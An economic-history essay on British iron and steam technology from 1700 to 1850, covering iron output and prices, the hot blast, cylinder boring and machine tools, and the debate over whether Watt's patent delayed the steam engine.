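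Puddling saved the 30 tons of wood that, by Wrigley's figure, ironmasters had needed for each ton of bar iron, but it did not save pig iron. A charcoal forge needed about 1.35 tons of pig iron to make a ton of bar, while puddling needed 1.47 tons until 1815 and 1.36 by 1825. Puddling also used coal, which the old forge did not burn in its refining fire. A puddling furnace burned very roughly a ton to a ton and a half of coal for each ton of iron, and reheating took additional coal.

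King (2005), in *The production and consumption of bar iron*, finds only two periods of rapid growth in English output between 1500 and 1815. The first, from 1540 to 1620, followed the arrival of the blast furnace and the charcoal forge. The second, from 1785 to 1810, came after forges began using coal. No comparable growth followed Darby's discovery in 1709, which suggests that coal did little to raise iron output while wrought iron still depended on charcoal. England and Wales made about 22,000 tons of bar iron in 1770. By King's estimates, the coal-based processes alone produced 15,600 tons in 1788, 55,400 in 1800 and nearly 107,000 in 1811. The figures after 1790 are less certain because no list of forges survives and King had to infer bar iron output from pig iron output.

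### The hot blast

In 1828 James Beaumont Neilson, who managed the Glasgow gasworks, patented a method of heating the air blown into blast furnaces. Ironmasters had long used cold air, and many believed it worked best because furnaces did better in winter. A blast furnace consumes more air by weight than ore and fuel combined. Cold air enters where the furnace has to be hottest, so some of the coke there burns merely to warm it. A separate stove could heat the air with cheap small coal instead.

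The Clyde ironworks near Glasgow was the first to try heating the air blown into the furnace. In 1829, with unheated air, the works used about 8 tons of coal to make the coke for one ton of pig iron. In 1830, with the air at about 300°F (150°C), it used a little over 5 tons. By 1833 the air was at about 600°F (315°C) and the works was burning raw coal instead of coke. A ton of iron then took about 2¼ tons of coal in the furnace, plus a few hundredweight to heat the air.

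Using raw coal instead of coke was itself a large saving, because coking had wasted much of the fuel. Ironmasters could now use raw coal because the hotter furnace carried more of the sulphur away in the slag. Scottish coal suited the method especially well, and Scotland became a major iron producer after 1830. The saving was probably smaller in districts where furnaces already needed less coal.

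By saving coal, the hot blast made iron cheaper, but it also made the price of iron depend less on the price of coal. If coke made up about the same share of the cost of pig iron as charcoal had in 1720, a 10 per cent fall in the price of coke would have made pig iron about 7 per cent cheaper, an elasticity of 0.7. A furnace that burned less than a third as much coal would have gained much less from the same fall in price.

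### How much iron, and at what price

Earlier historians estimated charcoal-era iron output by multiplying the number of furnaces by an assumed average. King worked mostly from the forges, which ran more steadily than the furnaces. He used trade lists and ironworks accounts to estimate what some 290 forges made each year, then calculated how much pig iron they must have consumed. For the period after 1788, he could use surveys of the furnaces themselves.

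| Year | Pig iron, in tons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1700 | 16,000 | Charcoal iron, England and Wales, leaving out the Weald in the south-east |
| About 1750 | 22,000 to 26,000 | The same |
| 1788 | 62,400 | 48,200 made with coke, 14,200 with charcoal |
| 1796 | 101,000 | Coke iron only |
| 1805 | 223,000 | Coke iron only |
| 1811 | 337,500 | Coke iron only |
| 1830 | About 680,000 | All pig iron |
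| 1840 | About 1.4 million | All pig iron |
| 1850 | About 2.25 million | All pig iron |

The figures up to 1811 are King's, and the later ones come from trade counts. King's wartime peak is lower and earlier than in the historian Philip Riden's older series. Output fell sharply in 1816, after the war with France ended. In *Dataset*, the notes to his published data, King warns that his material for the 1830s may be unreliable. The total for 1850 is slightly below the Economics Observatory's figure of 2.5 million tonnes. These doubts do not alter the conclusion that output grew more than a hundredfold in 150 years.

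About half of all pig iron went to foundries in 1810, but by 1830 about 70 per cent went to forges to be made into wrought iron, which railways would soon need for their rails.

Prices are harder to follow, because the early figures are mostly what iron cost to make and the later ones are what buyers paid.

| Date | Pig iron, per ton | Bar iron, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| About 1710 | £7 with coke, £5 to £6 with charcoal (cost) | |
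| About 1720 | £5.70 with charcoal (cost) | |
| 1730s | Under £5 with coke (cost) | |
| 1750s | | £15.20 for Swedish iron (price in England) |
| 1760s to 1780s | | £15 falling to £12 with potting and stamping (cost) |
| About 1850 | A little over £2, Scottish (price) | £5 to £6 (price) |

Pig iron cost about 60 per cent less in 1850 than it had cost to make in 1720, and bar iron cost a little over a third of its price in the 1750s. The fall was larger in real terms, because most other goods became more expensive over the same period. Inflation and military demand kept bar iron expensive during the wars with France, and most of the fall came after 1815.

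Better ironmaking explains only part of the fall in the price of bar iron. A ton of Swedish iron cost £15.20 in the 1750s, of which £5.50 was Swedish and English duty. Without those taxes it would have sold for about £9.70, so comparing the full price with that of 1850 exaggerates what British ironmasters achieved. Still, coal had been useless to them in 1700, and by 1850 they were using it to make bar iron more than 40 per cent cheaper than the untaxed Swedish price.

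## Why did better engines have to wait for better boring and machine tools?

By the 1760s founders could cast as much iron as an engine needed, but they could not yet make the large cylinder that James Watt's engine depended on, which had to be round and straight along its whole length. When his backer John Roebuck asked what mainly held up building engines, Watt wrote back that it was "always smith-work". Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda quote the letter in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020) as evidence that Britain's skilled metalworkers mattered more than most economists have thought.

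### How founders made a cylinder

Newcomen's earliest cylinders were brass, which is soft and fairly easy to smooth by hand. Founders cast iron cylinders by pouring the metal around a core, which left a rough hole down the middle. At some works, men finished the inside entirely by hand, according to *Early Boring Mills* (Grace's Guide).

Other works used a boring mill, which turned a bar with cutters on it inside the hole. Gunfounders already bored cannon this way. The bars at Coalbrookdale kept breaking, so in 1734 the company ordered a new one from an anchor smith in Bristol. It was to be wrought iron, 12 feet long, 3 inches thick and "as true as may be", though the smith had only his hammer and his eye to make it straight.

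Smeaton built the best boring mill of the period at Carron in 1769. Its cutters sat around the rim of a heavy head at the end of a bar. Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770* explains that the bar had only a loose support at the driving end, so the head sagged and cut mainly along the bottom of the cylinder. Only the casting guided the head, so the mill could smooth a crooked or oval hole but not make it straight or round.

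### Why Watt's engine needed a closer fit

A Newcomen engine could work with such a cylinder because water covered the top of its piston. Where the piston fitted badly, some of the water trickled through the gap and kept the air out. This water did little harm in the cylinder below, because the engine already sprayed cold water into it on every stroke.

In the winter of 1763–64 Watt repaired a model Newcomen engine for the university in Glasgow. He found that it used three or four times as much steam as the cylinder could hold (Munro, 2012, *The Revolution in Mechanical Power*). In 1765 he thought of a solution, the separate condenser, a second vessel in which the steam condenses while the working cylinder stays hot.

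Watt kept the cylinder hot, so he could not seal the piston with water. Water leaking past the piston would have boiled and spoiled the vacuum. It would also have cooled the cylinder walls, which was the waste he wanted to end. He therefore closed the top of the cylinder and let steam press on the piston in place of cold air. Any gap around the piston then let steam escape into the vacuum below. This weakened the vacuum, so the engine lost power, and it burned more coal to replace the lost steam.

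A gap of a tenth of an inch all round the piston in a cylinder 48 inches wide has an area of about 15 square inches, the same as a hole more than four inches across. Soft packing around the piston can fill an even gap, but in an uneven cylinder, packing thick enough for the wide places jams in the narrow ones. To use invented figures, if the net pressure on the piston is normally 10 pounds per square inch and leakage raises the pressure underneath by 2 pounds, the engine loses a fifth of its power.

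Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. Nobody could bore him an accurate one, so he used iron hammered into shape, which History of Information notes was out of round. Isegoria's *How precision engineers created the modern world*, a blog post on a book by Simon Winchester, says he tried to plug the gaps with oiled leather, cork, a paste of paper and flour, and half-dried horse dung, among other things.

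### Wilkinson's boring mill

John Wilkinson patented a new way of casting and boring iron cannon in 1774. He built a machine to bore engine cylinders at his Bersham works in North Wales in about 1775, according to Grace's Guide.

Wilkinson ran a thick bar through the cylinder and supported it in bearings at both ends, and a water wheel turned it. The cutting head fitted closely around the bar and turned with it, while a toothed rack moved the head the length of the cylinder. The bar now guided the cutters, so they could cut a straight hole through a crooked casting. Every casting had different faults, but Wilkinson could use one good bar for many cylinders.

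Watt promised Smeaton that a 72-inch cylinder would be off by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point. A sixpence was roughly a thirtieth of an inch thick, so he was promising an error of about one part in 2,000. He wrote that another cylinder, about four feet wide, was off by less than the thickness of an old shilling. Isegoria takes that to mean a tenth of an inch, which seems too much, because a shilling of the time was about 6 grams of silver in a disc 26 millimetres wide and so less than half that thick.

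The first full-size Watt engines began work in 1776, eleven years after Watt thought of the condenser. Poor boring explains only part of the delay, since Watt spent much of that time earning a living as a surveyor, and Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773. Still, Watt had been trying to seal a bad cylinder since at least 1768, and he had engines at work within about two years of Wilkinson's new mill.

### One furnace, one engine

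According to Isegoria, Wilkinson had wanted a Watt engine for his bellows and solved the cylinder problem to get one. Once that engine was blowing his Shropshire furnace, his business contained a complete circuit of the loop:

1. Wilkinson's furnaces made iron, and his founders cast it into cylinders.
2. His mill bored the cylinders accurately enough for Watt's engine.
3. The engine blew air into the furnace.
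4. The stronger blast cut the furnace's use of coke by a third, by Munro's figure, which made the iron for the next engine cheaper.

The saving on the next engine was small. If coke made up 70 per cent of the cost of pig iron, using a third less coke would have made the iron about 23 per cent cheaper. If iron made up a fifth of the price of an engine (an invented figure), the next engine would have been less than 5 per cent cheaper. Cheaper iron also did not make the next cylinder any rounder. The accuracy of Wilkinson's boring came from the gun trade, which was outside the loop.

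Boulton and Watt later created a more direct loop by using steam to bore the cylinders of steam engines. They built their own works at Soho, near Birmingham, in 1795–96, where a 16-horsepower engine drove the boring mill and other machines. Grace's Guide describes nearly three years of changes to the mill after its first trial in December 1796, when it vibrated. The men replaced gears with a worm drive and then with belts, ordered a larger boring bar, and gave the mill a separate 3-horsepower engine. It was ready in October 1799 and took 27.5 days to bore its first cylinder, which was 64 inches wide. At that rate it could have bored only about thirteen such cylinders a year.

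A boring mill could not fix faults in other parts of the engine. Kelly and colleagues report that bad castings were the most common reason for poor performance in early Watt engines. Boilermakers riveted boilers together from small iron plates, and owners stopped the leaks with oatmeal or dung. Boilers remained a weak point until the mid-nineteenth century.

### How one machine tool made a better one

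Wilkinson's boring mill could cut no straighter than its bar, so a better mill required a straighter bar. Engineers made most of their progress on this problem between the 1790s and the 1850s, by building tools that needed less guidance by hand to shape metal.

Henry Maudslay started work at the Woolwich arsenal at twelve, filling cartridges, and later moved to its smithy, according to Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*. On an ordinary lathe of the time, the workman held the cutting tool against the spinning metal by hand. Maudslay's slide rest clamped the tool in a carriage that moved along straight guides, so the finished rod was about as straight as the guides, however unsteady the workman.

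In 1797 he used the same idea to cut screws. Gears connected the spinning metal to a long master screw, which pulled the carriage along by a fixed distance on every turn. Changing the gears changed the spacing of the threads. With a master screw of 10 threads to the inch, turning half as fast as the metal, the lathe cut 20 threads to the inch.

A lathe can cut a screw more accurate than its own master screw. The nut that drives the carriage is long, so it grips many threads at once and partly averages out their errors. The carriage therefore moves more evenly than the threads are spaced. After cutting the new screw, the engineer fits it to the lathe and repeats the process.

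Flat surfaces had a similar problem, because a mechanic without one has nothing to test a new one against. Two plates can fit each other exactly without being flat, if one is slightly hollow and the other slightly domed. Mechanics solved this by making three. If plate A is hollow, and plates B and C both fit it, then B and C must both be domed and will rock when placed together. The mechanic scrapes down the high spots and tries all the pairs again, until every pair fits, which can only happen when all three plates are flat.

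Engineers used flat plates as a standard for the guides of lathes and planing machines. A planing machine cuts flat surfaces in iron by moving the metal back and forth under a tool. Richard Roberts built one in 1817. Until then, Kelly and colleagues note, builders had made machine parts from wood wherever they could, because shaping iron plates by hand was expensive. Pig iron had been getting cheaper for decades, but many machine builders could not benefit fully from the lower price until they could also cut iron cheaply.

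Accuracy also let separate parts fit together without hand fitting. In the early 1820s the ironmaster William Hazledine had to supply thousands of iron links for two suspension bridges in Wales. Each link was about nine and a half feet long and needed a three-inch hole at each end, with the same distance between the holes in every link. His men bored one hole with a special machine, then turned the link round and, Grace's Guide presumes, fitted that hole over a peg to position the second. They turned the machine by hand, so its accuracy came from its design rather than from steam power.

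Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, extended this approach to the whole engineering trade. Each workshop had its own screw threads, so a customer who lost a bolt often had to go back to the maker. In 1841 Whitworth proposed a standard thread with sides at an angle of 55 degrees and a fixed number of turns per inch for each diameter. He also sold gauges, which let a workman check a part against a standard size. His finest measuring machine had a screw with 20 threads to the inch, driven by a wheel with 200 teeth. A second wheel, marked with 250 divisions, moved the first by one tooth per turn. One division therefore moved the end of the screw by:

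1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 = 1/1,000,000 of an inch

Machine tools formed a small feedback loop of their own. A better lathe made better screws and bars, which went into better lathes and boring mills. Customers outside the engine trade paid for much of the improvement. Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool making in the 1820s because its cotton mills needed so many cast-iron parts, and its workshops then began building locomotives.

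### Were mechanics the scarce input?

French inventors built some of these tools first. Jacques de Vaucanson made a lathe with a slide rest in about 1750, some forty years before Maudslay, and Senot built a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay did. Nobody in France developed either machine further. Kelly and colleagues think France had too few workmen who could build, repair and improve such machines.

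Even Britain was short of skilled workmen. In 1791 Boulton begged the engineer John Rennie to lend him a man for nine days. Rennie refused, complaining that Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best men. He added that the cotton trade had hired so many of London's clockmakers that hardly enough were left for ordinary work.

Stories like these show a shortage but not how much it mattered. To measure that, Kelly and colleagues compared England's 41 counties to see why some had a larger share of men working in textiles in 1831. They measured mechanical skill by counting mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties in the 1851 census, grouped by county of birth. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships in the 1790s. They also included farm wages in the 1760s, access to markets, distance from coal, water power, literacy and the number of banks in the comparison.

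| A county with 10 per cent more of this | Share of men in textiles in 1831 |
|---|---|
| Mechanics among its older men | About 21 per cent larger |
| Farm wages in the 1760s | About 44 per cent smaller |
| Access to markets | About 8 per cent larger |
| Distance from coal | No clear difference |

These figures come from elasticities of about 2 for skill, −6 for wages and 0.8 for markets. Literacy and banks made no clear difference either.

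But cotton mills were already spreading in the 1790s and may themselves have attracted or trained the mechanics. Kelly and colleagues therefore used an earlier predictor of skill, the fee for becoming a watchmaker's apprentice between 1750 and 1780. Where there were many skilled masters, they competed for apprentices and charged less. When Kelly and colleagues use only the differences in skill that these fees predict, the elasticity rises to about 3.2, but with so few counties the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. The method also assumes that fees were connected with textiles only through skill. Fees might have been low simply because a county was poor, but dividing them by local wages barely changed how well they predicted skill. Kelly and colleagues published a revised version in 2023 with the same main conclusions.

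The study is limited evidence about the steam loop because it explains where men spun and wove, and most cotton mills before 1800 ran on water. When Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test on metalworking, nearness to coal and a long local history of metalworking explained most of the pattern, and the number of mechanics added nothing to the explanation. The case that a shortage of skill held back the steam engine therefore rests mainly on accounts of difficulties like Watt's.

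The study also does not show that coal was irrelevant. Counties near coal had more mechanics, and Kelly and colleagues argue that cheap heat had built up the metal trades of Birmingham, Sheffield and the Liverpool area over centuries. Controlling for mechanics therefore also removes this effect of coal from the comparison. They also mention separate research linking the spread of steam engines to growth in skilled labour, so engines may have helped produce the mechanics who built later engines.

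Historians disagree about where the skill came from. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied 759 mechanics and engineers and argue that such men made the small improvements that made great inventions profitable. Mokyr (2021) credits British apprenticeship for their ability. Nuala Zahedieh replies that he neglects demand, and that the Atlantic slave economy created much of the market for skilled metalwork.

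Robert Allen's argument that high wages made machines profitable seems to conflict with the finding that industry grew in low-wage counties. He had defended it in an earlier exchange with the historian Jane Humphries, who thought that factories had exploited the cheap labour of women and children. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen 2013), he replied that explaining why machines appeared in Britain requires comparing Britain with other countries. In the early 1830s, real wages for men, women and children were all 40 to 45 per cent higher in Britain than in France. He also treated skill as partly a result of high wages, because well-fed children with some schooling grew into stronger and more capable workers.

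Both findings can be true, because wages in Lancashire could be low for England and still high for Europe. By Allen's figures, a building labourer in northern England between 1700 and 1760 earned about one and a half times what a family needed for bare subsistence. A labourer in London earned three times the subsistence level, while one in Italy earned only just enough to live on.

The disagreement is sharper over France. Kelly and colleagues say that English labourers cost their employers no more than French ones for the same work, because they did more in a day. They also say that highly skilled men were considerably cheaper in England, and that some left for France to earn more. If so, Britain's advantage in building engines came partly from cheap mechanics. This need not contradict Allen. His argument depends on wages being high compared with the price of machines, and cheaper mechanics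 would have made machines cheaper.

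## Did Watt's extended patent slow the steam engine?

Once Wilkinson could bore an accurate cylinder, Watt had an engine that worked. But a 1775 Act of Parliament barred anyone else from building one without his permission until 1800. Some economists think this monopoly delayed the steam engine by more than a decade, while others think it did little harm or even helped.

### How the separate condenser saved coal

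Watt first tried to save steam without changing Newcomen's basic design. He built a cylinder of wood instead of metal and sprayed in only enough cold water to condense the steam. The cylinder stayed hotter, but the engine lost power. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so some of the spray turned to steam and pressed back against the piston.

The separate condenser gave Watt a hot cylinder and a good vacuum at the same time. His pumping engine worked like this:

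1. Steam from the boiler enters the closed cylinder above the piston. The space below the piston is open to the condenser, where there is a partial vacuum, so the steam pushes the piston down and the beam lifts the pump rod.
2. At the bottom of the stroke, the valves to the boiler and the condenser close. Another valve opens and lets the steam flow from above the piston to below it. The pressure is now equal on both sides, and the weight of the pump rod pulls the piston back up.
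3. The valve to the condenser opens again. The used steam rushes out of the cylinder and condenses in a jet of cold water, while fresh steam enters above the piston for the next stroke.
4. An air pump clears water and air from the condenser, which would otherwise fill up and lose its vacuum.

Engineers compared engines by their duty, the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. Nuvolari gives an average of 5.6 million for Newcomen engines in 1769. Smeaton then built an experimental engine and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions. His improved Newcomen engine of 1772 reached nearly 9.5 million, the highest duty of any engine without a separate condenser. Watt's engine reached 18 million at first, more than three times the Newcomen average but only about twice the duty of Smeaton's engine. It later reached 26 million.

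### What the patent covered

Watt's patent of January 1769 was for "a method of lessening the consumption of steam and fuel in fire engines". He had heard that courts threw out patents with unclear descriptions, and he told his friend William Small that he had added drawings, as Bottomley notes in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (2016). But on the advice of Small and Boulton, he wrote the specification as a set of principles rather than for one engine design.

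In a later dispute, Watt claimed that the patent covered six inventions:

- a cylinder with a closed top
- a piston pushed by steam instead of air
- a casing of steam around the cylinder
- the separate condenser
- the air pump
- a piston sealed with oil instead of water

Nuvolari points out that the claims to the closed cylinder and the steam-driven piston would have covered any engine that used steam to push the piston. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of early high-pressure engines, Watt had thought of engines that worked "by the force of steam only", with no vacuum, but he never built one. The engineer Joseph Bramah complained to a judge in 1797 that Watt wanted to "lock up the brains and hands of every inventive genius". Nuvolari thinks it more likely that Watt's claims were vague because his engine was still at an early stage.

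An ordinary patent lasted fourteen years, so Watt's would have expired in January 1783. By early 1775 he had spent six of those years without bringing an engine into use. Boulton, his new partner, had him ask Parliament for more time, and Watt argued that he needed more money to finish the work. Parliament passed an Act extending the patent to 1800, the first such extension in 25 years. The Commons rejected an amendment that would have made him let others use the invention, under a kind of compulsory licence.

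Johnson found in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* (2016) that the statesman Edmund Burke opposed the bill to extend Watt's patent, but that there is no evidence he spoke in the debates and the Commons never held a counted vote on it. This casts doubt on the popular story that Burke spoke eloquently against the bill and lost the vote. In the same session he supported a longer patent for a porcelain maker who was a political friend, so he was not against patents in general.

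### A share of the coal saved

At first, Boulton and Watt built few engines themselves. They supplied the design and supervised the work, while customers bought most of the parts from other firms. The partners made their money from royalties, usually charging a third of the value of the coal a pumping engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

In 1779 Smeaton found that Newcomen engines in Cornwall had an average duty of 7.1 million. The table below shows an example in which a mine replaces an engine with that average duty, which burned 100 tons of coal at 16 shillings a ton, with a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million.

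| | Newcomen engine | Watt engine with royalty | Watt engine without royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 100 tons | 39 tons | 39 tons |
| Cost of coal | £80 | £32 | £32 |
| Royalty | None | £16 | None |
| Total | £80 | £48 | £32 |

The owner saved 40 per cent even after paying the royalty, which explains why Cornish mines bought the engine. But the royalty raised the cost of running the engine by half, so that cost fell by a third when the patent expired.

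A colliery that burned unsaleable coal saved almost nothing by burning less of it, so it had little reason to buy Watt's engine, with or without the patent. It could keep using Newcomen's engine, which anyone was free to build. The patent therefore did little to weaken the link between engines and coal mining. It mattered most where engine owners had to pay for their coal.

### Rivals and lawsuits

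Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented the compound engine in July 1781. In a compound engine, steam pushes a piston in a small cylinder and then passes into a larger one, where it expands and pushes again. Watt wrote to Boulton about the engine within six days. According to *BIAS Journal No 13 1980*, a journal of industrial archaeology, the partnership of John Jones and John Winwood in Bristol became a serious threat to Watt's business.

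In trials in 1791, Hornblower's engine performed duties of 14.8 and 27.2 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, so at its best it roughly matched Watt's. It also used a condenser. When Hornblower asked Parliament to extend his own patent, Boulton and Watt opposed him and called his engine "direct and palpable plagiarism". He did not get the extension.

Edward Bull had worked on Boulton and Watt's engines in Cornwall before he built his own. He turned the cylinder upside down and set it directly over the mine shaft, so the engine needed no beam, but he kept the separate condenser. Boulton and Watt sued him. In 1795 the judges split evenly on whether the patent was valid, and some Cornish mines withheld their royalties while the question remained open.

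The courts settled the dispute in 1799, the year before the patent expired, when all four judges of the King's Bench found for Watt, including Lord Kenyon, who was "not one of those who greatly favour patents". The defendants were Jabez Hornblower, Jonathan's brother, and his partner Maberly, so the court did not rule on Jonathan's compound engine. According to *William Symington and James Watt's Patent*, an account of another rival, the firm spent much of the 1790s in litigation against what Watt called "hordes of pirates".

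### The case against the patent

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that patents generally do more harm than good, and Watt is their opening example. Boldrin and Levine, in *James Watt*, an extract from their 2008 book, make three main claims about the steam engine:

- The patent stopped engineers from developing high-pressure engines until 1800. William Murdoch, who worked for Boulton and Watt, had made a high-pressure steam carriage in the early 1780s, and Boldrin and Levine put the delay at about sixteen years.
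- The patent also blocked the compound engine, because Hornblower could not use it without a condenser. Arthur Woolf revived the idea in 1804.
- High royalties and the lack of competition kept most potential users from adopting steam.

Boldrin and Levine have softened one conclusion of *Against Intellectual Monopoly*. In an earlier draft, they wrote that the evidence suggested Watt had set back the Industrial Revolution by "a decade or two". In the extract, they only ask whether he did, although they still give sixteen years as the delay to high-pressure steam.

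The economists George Selgin and John Turner have disputed the account since an earlier version appeared in a 2003 lecture. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they called it a distorted summary of the historical record. Boldrin and Levine revised their account for the book, but Selgin and Turner replied in *Watt, Again?* (2011) that the new version shared many of the old faults. In a comment quoted on the blog *contra ip* (2012), Selgin said they "didn't pretend to refute" the wider case against patents, only the use of Watt to support it.

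### Why high pressure mattered

The best way to save more coal was to let steam expand in the cylinder. If the engine admits steam for only part of the stroke and then closes the valve, the trapped steam keeps pushing as it expands, though more and more weakly. For steam that enters at a pressure P during the first 1/r of the stroke, the average pressure over the whole stroke is roughly:

P × (1 + ln r) / r

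If the valve closes after a quarter of the stroke, r is 4 and the average pressure is about 0.6P, so the engine gets about 60 per cent of the push from a quarter of the steam. But some of that push, say 5 pounds per square inch (an invented figure), goes into overcoming friction and the imperfect vacuum.

| Steam pressure, in pounds per square inch | Net push with steam admitted throughout | Net push with steam admitted for a quarter of the stroke | Gain in work from the same steam |
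|---|---|---|---|
| 15, about the pressure of the air | 10 | 4 | About 60 per cent |
| 60 | 55 | 31 | About 120 per cent |

At low pressure, the engine saves steam but loses 60 per cent of its power. At high pressure, it saves more steam and is still three times as powerful as the low-pressure engine running on full steam. A biography of Richard Trevithick on Grace's Guide similarly reports that expansion was as likely to bring a loss as a gain in Watt's and Hornblower's engines.

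Low steam pressure is a serious problem for the claim about compound engines. Nuvolari notes that compounding clearly saves fuel only above about 60 pounds per square inch, and Hornblower's engine ran at about atmospheric pressure. Compound engines did not become a main line of development until the 1840s and 1850s, four decades after Watt's patent expired. The patent certainly hurt Hornblower, but it probably did not deprive the country of a much better engine.

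### Did the patent block high-pressure steam?

High-pressure steam can push a piston against the open air, so a high-pressure engine needs neither a vacuum nor a condenser and releases its used steam through a pipe. Trevithick, a Cornish engineer who had worked with Bull, took this approach. Grace's Guide dates his small cylindrical boilers and high-pressure engines from 1796, when Watt's patent still had four years to run. He and Andrew Vivian patented a high-pressure engine in 1802.

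Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that Watt's patent may have hastened the high-pressure engine. Trevithick revived high-pressure steam, an old idea that most engineers had given up, to avoid infringing the patent. They think fear of explosions was one of the real causes of the high-pressure engine's delay.

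High-pressure steam was dangerous because a riveted boiler that merely leaked at low pressure could burst at high pressure and kill people nearby. One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803, killing several people.

But some of the fear may have come from Watt himself, who spoke against high-pressure steam whenever he could. *High-Pressure, Part I* mentions the suspicion that he was protecting his business. If he did discourage other inventors, he did it through his reputation, which he could have done without a patent.

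How much the patent legally covered is a harder question. Boldrin and Levine read it as covering every kind of steam engine, and Watt's list of six inventions supports that reading. Selgin and Turner reply that English law allowed patents only on particular devices, not on general ideas. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, finds Selgin and Turner's argument about Watt persuasive, although he shares Boldrin and Levine's doubts about broad patents. The 1799 ruling partly supports both sides. Lord Kenyon upheld the patent as one for a "manufacture", which suggests a device, even though Watt's specification described principles.

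An inventor in the 1790s could not have known how the courts would rule, and that uncertainty could have discouraged him even if the law was on his side, though it did not stop Trevithick. Murdoch's carriage is weaker evidence for Boldrin and Levine than it looks, because Murdoch worked for Boulton and Watt, who could have stopped his project without a patent.

### Did it hold back adoption?

Boldrin and Levine calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt held his patents and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. The first figure is an average for 1760 to 1800, so it includes nine years before the patent. They estimate a total of about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800, and their method implies about 165,000 in 1830.

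Boldrin and Levine's estimates imply that total horsepower grew by 5.0 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, and by 5.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. An industry growing at a steady rate adds more each year, so most of the increase from 750 to 4,000 horsepower added per year is not evidence that the patent had held the industry back.

These totals include the Newcomen engines that other builders kept making while Watt's patent was in force. Boulton and Watt had built 496 engines by 1800, about a fifth of those on Kanefsky's list for the century. The patent could therefore have slowed the spread of efficient engines without changing the totals much.

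The patent's effect also depended on whether other builders could get a licence. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, who thought Boulton and Watt's refusal to license rival builders "clearly retarded" improvements. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, used new archival material to argue that the firm was reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. He considers the condenser an almost ideal example of a patent encouraging development. His chapter appeared in *The Battle Over Patents*, whose editors, Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), disclose that Hoover IP2, a research programme at Stanford, benefited from gifts from InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, which all rely heavily on patents.

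Even if Bottomley is right, a licence could come late and still cost money. The word "ultimately" allows for years in which a rival did not know whether he would be licensed or sued.

### The Cornish evidence

Cornwall offers the best test, because its mines paid a lot for coal and left good records of their engines. Boldrin and Levine joined Nuvolari in making the comparison in *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article for FEE, a free-market foundation. It gives these duties for the best engines:

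| Year | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| 1772 | 10 |
| 1777 | 18 |
| 1792 | 26 |
| 1814 | 55 |
| 1852 | 110 |

According to the article, duty rose by 3.8 per cent a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5 per cent a year from 1814 to 1852. Others have repeated these figures, including the Open Source Initiative in *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?*. But growth of 8.5 per cent a year for 38 years would multiply duty by 22, from 26 million to more than 570 million.

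The article appears to have divided the total percentage rise by the number of years. A rise from 10 to 26 million is 160 per cent, and 160 divided by 42 is 3.8. A rise from 26 to 110 million is 323 per cent, and 323 divided by 38 is 8.5. This ignores compounding, the fact that each year's growth builds on the last. The correct calculation for the later period is:

(110 / 26)^(1/38) − 1 ≈ 0.039

The correct rates are therefore 2.3 per cent a year before 1814 and 3.9 per cent after. Duty still grew faster in the later period, but the gap is much smaller.

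The choice of dividing year matters even more. Watt's patent expired in 1800, not 1814. The best duty was still 26 million in 1800, so the rates can be recalculated from that date.

| Dividing year | Growth a year before | Growth a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 1814, starting the later period at 26 million | 2.3 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| 1800, when the patent expired | 3.5 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

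Dividing at 1800 reverses the result. Neither split is a clean test, because the years before 1800 include the jump from Smeaton's engine to Watt's, which happened within five years. From 1777 to 1800, once Watt's engine was in use, duty grew by only 1.6 per cent a year, and after 1792 it did not grow at all. That fits Boldrin and Levine's argument. However, the figure of 26 million may be too low, because Nuvolari mentions two Watt engines in Cornwall that reached 32 and 35 million in 1792.

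According to FEE's article, for eleven years after the patent ended in 1800, mine owners were content to have stopped paying royalties and neglected to maintain or improve their engines. This is the bigger difficulty for the claim that the patent slowed the steam engine. If it had been holding back better engines, duty should have risen soon after it ended.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of mine managers, known as captains, decided to publish a monthly report on their engines. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected captain, to run it, and it became known as Lean's Engine Reporter. Each issue gave the main technical details of every engine, how its operators ran it and how well it performed. Engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them, and owners could see whether their engineers were falling behind.

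Mine captains hired engineers one job at a time, so an engineer with a high published duty could expect more work. He gained more from a good reputation than from keeping his methods secret. Trevithick did not patent the high-pressure pumping engine he put up in 1812, which became the basic Cornish design. By 1814 the best duty had more than doubled. Other engineers kept trying alternatives, including compound engines, and the best duty had doubled again by 1852.

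Nuvolari calls this "collective invention". Cornish residents took out only 15 of the 994 English patents on steam technology between 1781 and 1852, even though Cornwall had the most efficient engines. The article suggests that their experience with Watt had put them off patents.

This is good evidence that engineers could make rapid progress by sharing their designs. It is weaker evidence that Watt's patent had prevented the same progress earlier, because high-pressure steam and the Reporter arrived almost together, more than a decade after the patent expired. Cornwall was also unusual because its mines did not compete for customers as cotton mills did, so an owner lost little if a neighbour's engine improved. MacLeod and Nuvolari's survey of the British evidence, *Patents and Industrialization*, finds no consensus on whether early patent systems encouraged invention.

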